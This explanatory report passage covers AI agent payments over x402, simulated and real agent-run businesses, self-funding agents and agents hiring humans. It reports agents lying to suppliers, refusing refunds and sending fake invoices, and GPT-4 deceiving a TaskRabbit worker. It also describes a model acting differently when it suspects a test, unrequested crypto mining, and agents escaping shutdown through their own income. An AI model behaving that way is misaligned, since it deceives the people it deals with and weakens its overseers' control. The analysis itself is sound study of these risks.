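The website's figure has barely changed since. In June 2026 the website showed 72.41 million payments worth $24.24 million for the latest 30 days, according to Particle News' *Coinbase's x402 tops 100 million transactions on Base*. In July it showed about 75 million payments worth about $24 million, according to the cryptocurrency exchange LCX.

These counts are hard to believe. Ling and colleagues found 25.3 million payments on Base between January and late June. Adding every payment they found on Solana over the whole 280 days brings the total to 74.8 million, which is roughly the website's count for a single month. Polygon can't account for the rest, since its monthly payments grew all year and had reached only 8.1 million by August. The website's count is much closer to the figures for November 2025, when Base alone had 64.3 million payments. The site may still have been showing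 an old month, though the sources don't establish this.

#### What the Artemis filter removes

Artemis does not publish its filter's rules, because operators could then avoid them. The research firm Four Pillars reports that from November 2025 to February 2026 the filter classed an average of 64 percent of each day's payments as "gamed". In December, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, gamed payments made up 48 percent of all payments but 81 percent of the money.

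The filter seems to miss many fake payments. In the last two weeks of January, Artemis counted 2.2 million "real" payments on Polygon, well over half of its total across all chains. Four Pillars examined about 2.1 million Polygon payments from the same surge and found that 30 new wallets had made 92 percent of them. Nearly every payment was exactly one cent and went to the same address, and the new wallets slowed down together at the start of February. Artemis must have accepted most of these payments as real.

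The receiving address belongs to AISA, a platform that charges agents per request for data from sites such as X. Four Pillars concludes that the wallets could have been testing a real service or inflating its numbers. The same address received 5.7 million one-cent payments in Bitquery's August data. AISA also appears to operate lnpay, the largest internal cluster on Base, because lnpay's website describes its product as the AIsa Payment Gateway. One company may therefore account for a large part of the recorded traffic on two blockchains.

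Visa commissioned its research from Artemis, which counted 109.6 million payments after filtering. That is far more than the 20.5 million unattributed payments that Ling and colleagues found on Base, even with all their Solana payments added. Artemis must be counting many payments that Ling and colleagues would class as internal. Visa's total of $15.0 million does fall within their range for independent demand, though it covers more blockchains. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a somewhat higher total from the same partnership and reports that about 4,000 wallets account for 90 percent of the spending.

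Chainalysis, which also sells blockchain tracing, published a count in October 2026. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports it as 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, and attributes them all to AI agents. The total is close to the $52.7 million Hodge had before he removed anything.

| Source | Period | Blockchains | Payments included | Count | Value | What the source treats as agentic |
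|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 17 Sept 2025 to 23 June 2026 | Base | Known facilitators | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | No estimate; independent demand is $187,861 to $20.3 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to about Sept 2026 | Base, Solana, Polygon | Known facilitators | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.62 million left after screening |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Base, Polygon, Arbitrum, Ethereum, Optimism | All USDC transfers by signed authorisation | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Payments of about a cent or less, 71% of the count |
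| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to 3 Aug 2026 | Base | Known facilitators | 11.6 million | $639,049 | All of it, with no filter for wash trading |
| Levine | One 30-day period | Not specified | Left after Artemis's filter | Not given | $1.6 million | All of it |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana, Polygon | Left after Artemis's filter | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | All of it |
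| LCX, from x402's website | 30 days, July 2026 | Not specified | The protocol's own count | 75 million | $24 million | All of it |
| FintecDaily, from Chainalysis | To Sept 2026 | Base, Solana and others | x402 payments | 165 million | Over $50 million | All of it |

Bitquery counts anyone who pays very small amounts as an agent. By that definition, the busiest wallet on Base and the one-cent payments on Polygon make up 83 percent of all agent payments. The other payments number about 2.2 million a month. The one-cent payments alone add up to about $57,000, which is Bitquery's August total for agents on both blockchains. If the wallet on Base bought at a steady rate, it would have spent about $55,000 more, so the true total is probably nearer $112,000.

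### What agents buy

Analysts have to infer what a payment was for by identifying the seller from its address and checking what it sells. Most of the services Levine describes are tools for software developers. Firecrawl charges a cent to extract the contents of a web page, Browserbase rents out web browsers that software can control, and Freepik generates images. All three accept cards, but x402 lets an agent try them once without an account or a subscription.

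He also describes StableEnrich, which sells information from business directories and Google Maps for a few cents per request. Its customers are sales teams whose agents look up potential clients. These teams have no particular interest in cryptocurrency, which makes them the closest real counterpart to the soft-drinks company. Merit Systems, which built StableEnrich, also runs the x402scan index. Levine bought the data for his article from Allium through x402, for 47 cents in total. He gives no sales figures for any of these companies.

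According to FintecDaily, Chainalysis found that the largest category was inference, or paying a language model to produce an answer, followed by searches and data. A single answer might cost two cents and a piece of code eight cents. On Base, 87 percent of the payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents.

Hodge sorted the money spent on Base by type of seller and found that in late 2025 much of it went on speculation, including the creation of joke cryptocurrencies. One AI analysis service also received a burst of payments. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract. Buyers were spending on AI services again by mid-2026, but they reached them through one intermediary.

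The two accounts are compatible if most purchases are tiny requests for data and model output but most of the money is spent on other things. But operators such as lnpay sell access to these services, so unless Chainalysis removed payments within clusters, its ranking may partly reflect operators buying from themselves.

### Who keeps selling

The number of listings in Coinbase's catalogue overstates how busy the market is. In June 2026 Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but these shared only 811 payment addresses. Two websites had automatically generated more than three quarters of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them. When the researchers sent a request to each of the catalogue's 910 web hosts, only 474 replied with a demand for payment.

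Of the 811 addresses, 624 had received at least one payment. Their median lifetime income was $3.96. Only 249 had earned $10 or more, and 97 had earned $100 or more.

Bitquery counted every address that received a payment on Base instead of relying on the catalogue. It found 54,383 in August, and the median address received $2.50 that month. Of the 80,642 addresses that had received a payment in July, fewer than 6 percent received another in August. Almost all of the others had been paid only a few times.

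| Payments received in July 2026 | Sellers on Base | Still receiving payments in August |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 to 9 | 79,301 | 4.6% |
| 10 to 99 | 985 | 71.1% |
| 100 to 999 | 261 | 91.6% |
| 1,000 or more | 95 | 96.8% |

Bitquery treats the roughly 1,300 addresses with ten or more payments as the real base of regular sellers. This estimate is much better than 80,000 but probably still too high, because an operator that pays itself from its own wallets would also look like a busy seller that stays active from month to month.

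Most of the other addresses may not be sellers in any ordinary sense, because the statistics count any wallet that receives money through a facilitator as a seller, even if the payment is one cent from a friend. Jin and colleagues found 84,314 recipients and only 16,892 payers, or about five "sellers" for every buyer, and the catalogue could account for only a few hundred of the recipients. The x402 website showed more buyers than sellers in July, about 94,000 to 22,000.

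### "Low volume is normal at this stage"

Levine accepts that $1.6 million a month is very little, but he thinks it is the wrong measure. Stripe, Cloudflare and Vercel have connected their products to x402, and Google has included it in its own payments protocol. In his view, these companies are betting that agents will eventually do most of the buying, and today's sales are a poor guide to whether that will happen.

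Sellers have little reason to accept a new kind of payment before there are buyers, and buyers have little use for it before there are sellers, so the small numbers don't prove that agents will never buy much. But the same argument would apply to the first year of a payment system that later failed. It would be more convincing if the number of independent buyers were growing, and the evidence for growth is poor.

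The number of wallets paying on Base fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026. Jin and colleagues counted 16,892 buyers in July, only slightly more than the January figure. Daily payments on Base still rose, from about 145,500 in the first half of 2026 to about 313,000 in August. But if the busiest wallet bought at a steady rate, the others together made only about 59,000 payments a day in August. Hodge's count of probable agents rose in the spring and then fell back.

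Reports that use filtered totals disagree about the trend. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* put the value in May 77 percent below its November 2025 peak. Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) claimed in August that genuine volume had passed its earlier peak, with most of the growth on Polygon. Bitquery found the one-cent payments to AISA's address on Polygon, where 64 percent of the money went to a trading venue. A filter that let through either the one-cent payments or the transfers to the trading venue would show growth even if agents' services had no new customers.

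Subsidies also make early growth hard to interpret. Coinbase handled x402 payments for free until 1 January 2026, when it began charging a tenth of a cent per payment. That day, the number of payments on Base began its largest lasting fall, of about 684,000 a day. Several large clusters were shutting down in the same weeks, so Ling and colleagues do not attribute the whole fall to the fee. Still, the fee, which the seller pays, would hardly stop a company from buying a directory record it values at $0.006, but it would add up for somebody who sends himself millions of payments.

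## Can an agent earn enough to keep itself running?

Suppose the owner of the photo-checking agent stops adding money to its wallet but leaves the agent running. The agent keeps selling photo checks and uses the income to pay for its language model and server. It can keep operating without more money from the owner as long as its income covers those bills. Otherwise, it stops when the wallet is empty.

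An agent supports itself over some period if

*R* ≥ *M* + *H* + *F* + *L*

where *R* is its income from customers, *M* the cost of using the model, *H* hosting, *F* payment fees, and *L* losses such as refunds, thefts and mistakes. A shop would have to add stock, rent and wages to the right-hand side.

*R* includes only money from people who want what the agent sells, so gifts and wash trading do not count. Free human help is also a subsidy. If an engineer spends an afternoon undoing the agent's mistakes, her pay for that time counts as a cost, even if somebody else pays it.

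An agent that fails this test can still run for a long time on savings, so running for a long time is not evidence that an agent supports itself. The number of months it can last is its wallet balance divided by its monthly shortfall.

### The sums for a typical seller

Bitquery found that the median address selling through x402 on Base received $2.50 in August 2026. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, provides a rough estimate of what an agent's model costs to run. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that having OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol manage a simulated vending machine for a year costs $104, or $8.67 per simulated month.

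If the photo-checking agent needs about as much model use each month, it falls $6.17 short, leaving aside hosting and losses. Earning $2.50 a month at $0.006 per sale takes about 417 sales, which is within Coinbase's free monthly allowance, so the agent pays no fees. To break even, it would need about 1,530 sales a month, allowing for Coinbase's charge on sales after the first thousand. If its owner had left $300 in the wallet, that would cover the shortfall for about four years.

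These sums are only a guide. A photo checker may need much more or much less model use than a vending machine, and many of the addresses used to calculate the median probably don't belong to agents. A seller that only looks up records in a database doesn't need a language model, so it could make a profit on $2.50 a month if its hosting were nearly free.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether a model can run a small business for a long time without losing track of it. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model searches for suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and refills the vending machine. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay that fee for more than ten days in a row. Simulated customers' purchases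 depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week.

The original version was gentler. The second one added suppliers that overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds.

For three recent models, the last column of the table shows the average final balance minus the $500 starting balance and the price of running the model. The balance may already reflect some charge for the model's text, in which case the last column is slightly too low.

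| Model | Average final balance | Model cost for the year | Gain after both deductions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

All three meet the condition easily, and the scores have risen fast. Earlier in the year, Futurism reported a leading balance of just over $8,000, for Claude Opus 4.6. But the models are still far from expert. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance. Andon Labs' trend line for the best models rises by $822 a month. If the trend stayed linear, which is uncertain, the models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000.

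Competition reduces an agent's earnings. Andon Labs also ran four games in which GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each had a machine at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of them but averaged $10,530, about a quarter less than it made alone.

Some of the simulated profit came from conduct that could be expensive in real life. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. A real wholesaler who found out might stop supplying the business, and a real customer could dispute the charge with her bank. Both would add to *L*.

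Dishonesty does not seem to be necessary, however. Astra has the highest score of all, and Andon Labs says it never lied. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

Newer models also recognize the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had come only twelfth. The model recalled the paper about the benchmark, including the formula for demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its score may reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested more than how it would run a shop. Knowing the demand formula could also raise another model's score.

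### Vending machines with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same business with real goods in Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the company's chat system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

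Claudius began with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it took a joke about engraved tungsten cubes seriously and sold them. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

For the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and gave the agent better tools, such as records of its customers and of what it had paid for stock. It also added a second agent to act as chief executive. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared. It credited much of this to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and thought the chief executive agent had helped little.

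This is the most encouraging result with real customers, but it falls short of showing that the shop could support itself. The positive margin means only that goods sold for more than they cost. The shop might still not have earned enough to pay for its model or for the people who built its tools and carried its boxes. The customers were also unusual because they worked for the company that makes Claude. Some enjoyed tricking it, but they gave the shop steady business without advertising.

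A similar machine in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom did worse. It went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This machine also had a second agent as chief executive.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reviewed the company's real machines up to that point and found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. The company blamed poor long-term planning and a tendency to put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One agent sold credit towards future purchases on such generous terms that it was in effect borrowing from its customers at a very high interest rate. The models of 2026 do much better in simulations of this work, so these earlier failures are weak evidence of how a new model would perform.

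### The shop that Luna runs

Andon Labs began a harder test on 1 April 2026, when it opened Andon Market, a gift and book shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card, and instructions to make a profit.

Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff on the job site Indeed, interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and picked two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

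The founders were right. Etailment reports that just over $60,000 of the budget remained by mid-September. The shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about the same on Claude. Five months' rent came to another $37,500, so the shop needed almost three times its income to pay for Claude and rent, before stock and wages. If the budget keeps falling by about $8,000 a month, it will last another seven or eight months.

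Some of the trouble came from ordinary bad shopkeeping, such as Luna pricing a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when it normally sells for $25. A visitor in September found no customers in the shop. But a human manager might also have lost money in the first five months of a new shop on an expensive street, and nobody has run a matching shop under a human for comparison. 世界新聞網's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* describes the loss as clever marketing for Andon Labs. If so, the company may be content to pay for it.

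Luna's record with its staff shows how much human help a shop like this still receives. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

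Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) mentions an employee who served as Luna's main human contact. A business paying for this supervision would be further from breaking even than the budget suggests.

The company opened a café in Stockholm on similar lines, managed by an agent called Mona. The boom in the title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) refers to the first two weeks. Curiosity could have drawn customers for that long, and the café could have had strong sales without making a profit.

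### Starting a business from nothing

Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents with real money, gave its agents much less than the lease and shopfront Luna began with. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a simple iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to make it grow. It had its own Mac, unlimited use of the model and $350. By the end, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The agent spent $99.50 of that, so the remaining $347 or so presumably went on the model.

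*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) reports a later trial in which seven models each had 72 hours, $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Together they spent about $360 on real transactions and ran up about $2,800 in model fees, or $133 per agent per day, even though nearly all of them chose to sleep most of the time. An agent that had to pay those fees out of its own $300 would have run out of money in just over two days.

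Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. If anyone had paid, the money would have looked like revenue for a few days, but the agent would have owed it back. A test of self-support based only on the bank balance would reward such invoices.

Bottleneck's agents earned nothing in three days, but plenty of people would also have failed to find a first customer in that time. The trial is better evidence about cost, since the agents used hundreds of dollars of model time without finding a customer. Vending-Bench gives the agent a machine in a place where simulated customers already come to buy, so the agent only has to serve them well. Bottleneck's agents had to find customers themselves, which probably explains much of the gap between the simulated profits and the real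 losses.

### Agents that got rich without customers

A few agents have held far more money than any of these businesses made. The best-known early case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, connected to an X account in 2024. Its strange posts attracted the investor Marc Andreessen, who gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October somebody else created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a joke in the bot's posts, and people sent some of the coins to its wallet. The bot promoted GOAT, speculators drove up the price, and newspapers began writing about the first AI millionaire.

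The starting money was a gift, and nearly all the rest came from people betting that others would pay more for the coin later. Ayrey ran the software and could have switched it off. Two years later, Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away 52 million tokens, made its money in much the same way, but its wallet also collected a fee on every trade.

Such fees are harder to dismiss than a gift because they can continue without further generosity. If they covered the agent's bills for years, it would in a sense pass the test. But traders paid them because the agent was famous, and only a few agents can be famous at once, so the photo-checking agent could not count on them.

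Conway, a project launched in 2026, aims to build agents that support themselves. Its "Automaton" agents are meant to hold a wallet and pay for their own computing. An agent that can't pay stops running, so over time it must earn at least as much as it spends. This design doesn't help an agent find customers. Somebody also has to put the first money into the wallet, because an agent with no money can't buy the computing it needs to earn any.

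It would be hard to check whether one of these agents supports itself, since its creator could be wash trading by paying it through accounts that pose as customers. Failed agents also disappear, so the ones still running are those that earned enough or had owners who kept funding them. A convincing case would need the agent's full accounts, including who funded each of its customers, over a period much longer than its starting money could have covered.

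An Automaton also depends on others to keep running. Whoever runs the software can stop it, and so can the company that rents out the server, even if the Automaton pays on time.

### Why an agent's income could be a danger sign

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both argued that a capable AI would tend to seek resources whatever its final goal. Money helps an agent cure a disease, win at chess or sell soft drinks, so an agent that plans well has a reason to get more of it even if nobody told it to. The same argument implies that the agent has a motive to avoid being switched off.

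Another, more practical worry is that an agent with its own income could keep running after its owner dies or loses interest. Normally the payments would stop and the agent would too, which is a safeguard. An agent that made a surplus could also rent more servers and run copies of itself, as in the cloud-computing business that Buterin imagined in 2014.

Researchers have seen behaviour that resembles the first step. Alibaba's ROME agent started mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked to, its developers reported. In a simulation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose supplies it would control. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes this as power-seeking, but the simulation's only aim was to make money, and a human wholesaler might have had the same idea. The plan strongly suggests that the model can see the value of control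 over others, but it is weak evidence that the model would seek control in a job where nobody had told it to maximise profit.

The main objection is that earning money, staying in operation and escaping control are separate abilities. Luna has earned about $20,000, but a monitoring system compares its behaviour with its instructions, and Andon Labs' staff can overrule it at any time. Even if the shop made a profit, the company would still hold the lease and could turn Luna off. Truth Terminal had enough money to pay its bills for a long time, but its owner remained in charge. A computer virus, by contrast, can evade removal for years while earning nothing. The UK's AI Security Institute accordingly tests models separately on obtaining money, copying themselves to new computers and staying there.

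The objection is right that profit alone wouldn't make an agent dangerous, but earning money could still add to the risk, because each of an agent's abilities makes the others more useful. An agent that had copied itself to a rented server, for example, would need to pay the rent, so its income would matter a great deal.

The agent might not need to earn anything, however, if it could use somebody else's computers without permission. Someone else would then pay *M* and *H*, and even $2.50 a month would be a surplus. This makes the mining in ROME's training worrying, because mining is rarely profitable unless someone else pays for the electricity, in which case it always is. Anyone watching for agents that could survive on their own should therefore look at unexplained computing bills as well as sales.

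The choice of model affects who can stop an agent that supports itself. Anthropic or OpenAI can close the account of an agent that rents Claude or GPT, but if the agent runs a model that anyone can download, its owner or a hosting company has to stop it. GLM-5.3, which is downloadable, finished Vending-Bench's simulated year with an average of $8,164, so the business skill that the benchmark measures is already available outside the large companies' control. An agent running on it would still lack customers, which was the main reason money ran out in the real trials.

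## How do AI agents hire humans, and how often does it happen?

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had got a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. During a safety test before its release, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. People often retell this as the story of an AI that thought of hiring a human and did it alone.

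### What happened on TaskRabbit

*The TaskRabbit example*, the Alignment Research Center's transcript of its test, shows that the testers gave the model a lot of help. They told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening a 2Captcha account also required solving a CAPTCHA, so the model's task was to hire a human to open the account. The prompt included a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and the details of a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and told it what appeared on the screen.

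The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker from the site's list. About 15 minutes after they began to chat, the worker had opened the account, which completed the task in the prompt. The model then tried to log in to check the account and encountered another CAPTCHA. It planned to pass the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced that plan with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

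The model followed the hint and sent the worker a screenshot. The worker's answer was correct, but the site then showed a second puzzle. When the model asked for help with that one, the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. The worker may have believed the excuse, and solved the puzzle. The model left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip, but the puzzle had expired by the time it returned to 2Captcha, and the researcher ended the test.

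Sources disagree about whether the testers also prompted the lie. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the testers nudged the model twice, the second time when the worker asked his question. OpenAI's summary, reproduced in Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), says the model was "prompted to reason out loud". But asking a model to reason aloud is different from asking it to lie, and the only step the transcript marks as written by a human is the suggestion to ask the worker again. The model probably came up with the lie itself, although the testers had already given it a human name to use.

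In *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the blogger thinkingaides objects that a fair tester would have stopped once the worker had opened the account. The testers had a reason to continue, since they wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond what the model could manage alone, and they say they helped it past obstacles that seemed trivial. Their test is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have hired a worker without help, though it is good evidence that the model would deceive one to finish a job.

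It also wasn't new for software to get CAPTCHA answers from people. Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* pointed out at the time that plenty of companies already sold them. Taskrabbit now offers a connector for Anthropic's Claude. According to Anthropic's *Taskrabbit Booking Assistance*, the connector can list available services and generate a link, which suggests the customer still makes the booking.

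### A RentAHuman job from start to finish

RentAHuman gives agents a more direct way to hire people. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). ForkLog's *AI Agents Can Now Hire Humans via New Platform* quotes Liteplo's announcement that an agent could rent a person with a single MCP call, but a complete job takes several calls. Using the manual for RentAHuman's MCP software, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, we can follow the soft-drinks company's five-dollar photograph through the system.

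The photographer first creates a profile with her skills, location and hourly rate. The French technology site Clubic reported rates of $10, $25 and $50 in September 2026. These are asking rates, which may be very different from what people earn.

The agent also needs an account. It can register itself with a name and an email address and get an API key immediately, with no human involved. Or it can generate a short code that the employee enters on the website to link the agent to her account.

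The agent can then search for people by skill, price or name, read their reviews, message one of them and hire that person directly. Or it can post a $5 bounty that describes the photograph and names the shop. It can hire up to 500 people with one bounty. The employee could also post the same bounty herself through the website, and a script could post it through the API.

When somebody applies, RentAHuman can notify the agent's software. The agent reads the applications and accepts or rejects each one. For simple photo jobs, the agent can instead let people upload their pictures immediately.

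The next step is to put the payment in escrow. With a standard account, the agent receives a link to a Stripe checkout page, where somebody has to pay by card. The manual's instructions for booking a service assume that the human operator pays. An agent can therefore register, search and choose a worker by itself, but may still need a person to approve the payment. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile of the company's API, also lists escrow payments in USDC and a wallet with spending controls, which could remove the need for that approval. Customers with large "enterprise" accounts pay only after confirming that the work is finished.

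The photographer goes to the shop, takes the picture and uploads it as proof. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* tells clients to compare the proof with the task before approving it. Once the client approves, the money leaves escrow.

If the client does nothing, the money goes to the worker, which in the manual's sample job happens two days after the deadline. The basic ERC-8183 contract refunds the client if the evaluator does nothing, so RentAHuman's rule is better for a photographer whose client has lost interest or had a software crash. A client unhappy with the picture can open a dispute, which freezes the money until RentAHuman's staff decide. A photographer who goes to the shop before anyone has accepted her application may have no money in escrow to claim.

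### Fees, and the move away from cryptocurrency

Clubic reported in September that RentAHuman charges clients 18 percent on top of the worker's pay for jobs that use escrow, so the five-dollar photograph costs the client $5.90. The worker receives the full five dollars but pays for her own travel and taxes. If she spends two dollars on a bus to the shop, she has three dollars left, before taxes, for an hour's work.

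Workers on RentAHuman received stablecoins at launch, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a choice of cryptocurrency, Stripe or platform credits. By September, Clubic was describing withdrawals through Stripe Connect, which lets marketplaces pay people in ordinary money and handles some of the identity checks.

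Clients had shown little interest in cryptocurrency from the start. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 bounties that were public on the site on 20 February 2026. Of these, 290 were priced in dollars or euros and 13 in a cryptocurrency.

This makes sense for jobs of this size, since a fixed card fee of 30 cents is about 1 percent of a $25 job. Cryptocurrency may still suit some workers, because profiles on RentAHuman list more than 100 countries and Stripe may not serve them all.

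### Assistants with people behind them

An agent can also get human help without posting a job, because some companies that sell AI assistants keep people ready to take over. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg retells a CNBC report on three of them: Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo. The customer makes a request, the software does what it can, and a person does the rest.

Dazzle belongs to Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo. She described a customer who wanted a new roof, a window repair and a glass table top. The AI confused the two kinds of glass and started considering whether the table top would fit the window. A human noticed the mistake and took over. Wajo uses people to make phone calls and to solve CAPTCHAs, which GPT-4 also had its TaskRabbit worker do.

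When Duckbill opened to the public, customers dealt only with human assistants, who used a language model to work faster, according to Fast Company's *Duckbill blends AI and human intelligence for personal assistant service*. Duckbill now also sells an API that lets other developers' software send tasks to its workers, and it divides each task into smaller parts that people can do reliably.

Humwork offers a similar service for office work. In its launch announcement, Y Combinator's *Humwork*, it promises to connect a stuck agent with an engineer, lawyer or other expert within 30 seconds.

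These services differ from RentAHuman in who chooses the worker. On RentAHuman, the soft-drinks company's agent would have to compare strangers and judge their photographs, whereas Duckbill has already vetted its workers and decides how to use them. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a much older marketplace for small online tasks, is closer to RentAHuman. In its *Participation Agreement*, Amazon calls the site a venue and disclaims control over the quality of the work and clients' ability to pay.

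A customer may not know when a person has taken over from the AI. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp*, an October 2026 article about assistants in messaging apps, notes that a reply may come from an AI, a human or both. Someone might tell a program about a medical problem they would not mention to a stranger. Dazzle and Duckbill say they check their workers, but a customer may still not know who is reading a particular message.

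An AI assistant can also hand a task over to a person too late. One man in Bengaluru asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. The AI made bookings on three platforms and phoned the delivery worker every minute until the worker begged the customer to stop the calls.

The companies argue that tasks requiring real-world judgement still need people. They have a commercial interest in saying so because they sell human help, but their spending supports the claim, since software that could reliably phone a dentist would be cheaper than the staff they pay. CDO Magazine reports that in experiments by Upwork, adding a human freelancer raised an AI agent's completion rate by 70 percent or more. Upwork sells freelancers' time and ran the experiments itself, so the finding that freelancers helped is more convincing than the reported size of the gain.

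These handovers may well be more common than bounties, because they are part of products people use for everyday errands. None of these companies reports how many occur, so a study of RentAHuman cannot show how often AI systems in general pass work to people.

### Who posts the bounties?

RentAHuman's server assigned each bounty an identifier based on how the poster logged in. Of the 303 bounties Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded, 204 came from the website, 47 from MCP and 52 from the API, so MCP and the API together accounted for 99 bounties, or 32.7 percent.

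The 99 bounties came from 10 MCP identities and 18 API keys, and the five busiest accounts posted 49 of them. The share fell from about 39 percent in the first five days of the data to 24 percent afterwards, which suggests that developers tried the new tools at launch and many then lost interest.

Some of the posting was clearly automated. The busiest MCP account posted 20 bounties under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", with a median of 28 seconds between posts. The instructions for another set of bounties were to send results to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, so workers who followed them would have sent the results to their own computers. A person would probably have noticed this mistake, so an unchecked program probably wrote these bounties.

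None of this shows that an AI decided to hire anyone, because the same channel can serve very different decisions:

| How the bounty gets posted | Recorded channel | Did an AI decide to hire? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee fills in the form on the website | Web | No |
| An employee tells a chatbot to post a job that she has described | MCP | No |
| A script posts the same job every morning | API | No |
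| An agent finds no directory with the answer and offers $5 for a photo | MCP or API | Yes |
| The same agent fills in the form through a browser | Web | Yes |

Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7 percent (99 of 303 bounties) a lower limit on automated activity, because an automated browser would look like a person using the website. The share that AIs decided to post could be higher or lower. People could have written the scripts and instructions behind all 99, and agents could have posted some of the other 204.

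*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an article in El País, reports a later count by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT and the startup Honor Education. Of the 779 listings he analysed, 676 (87 percent) were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The user or the platform sets the label, and YeckehZaare warned that it can't be checked using the public data.

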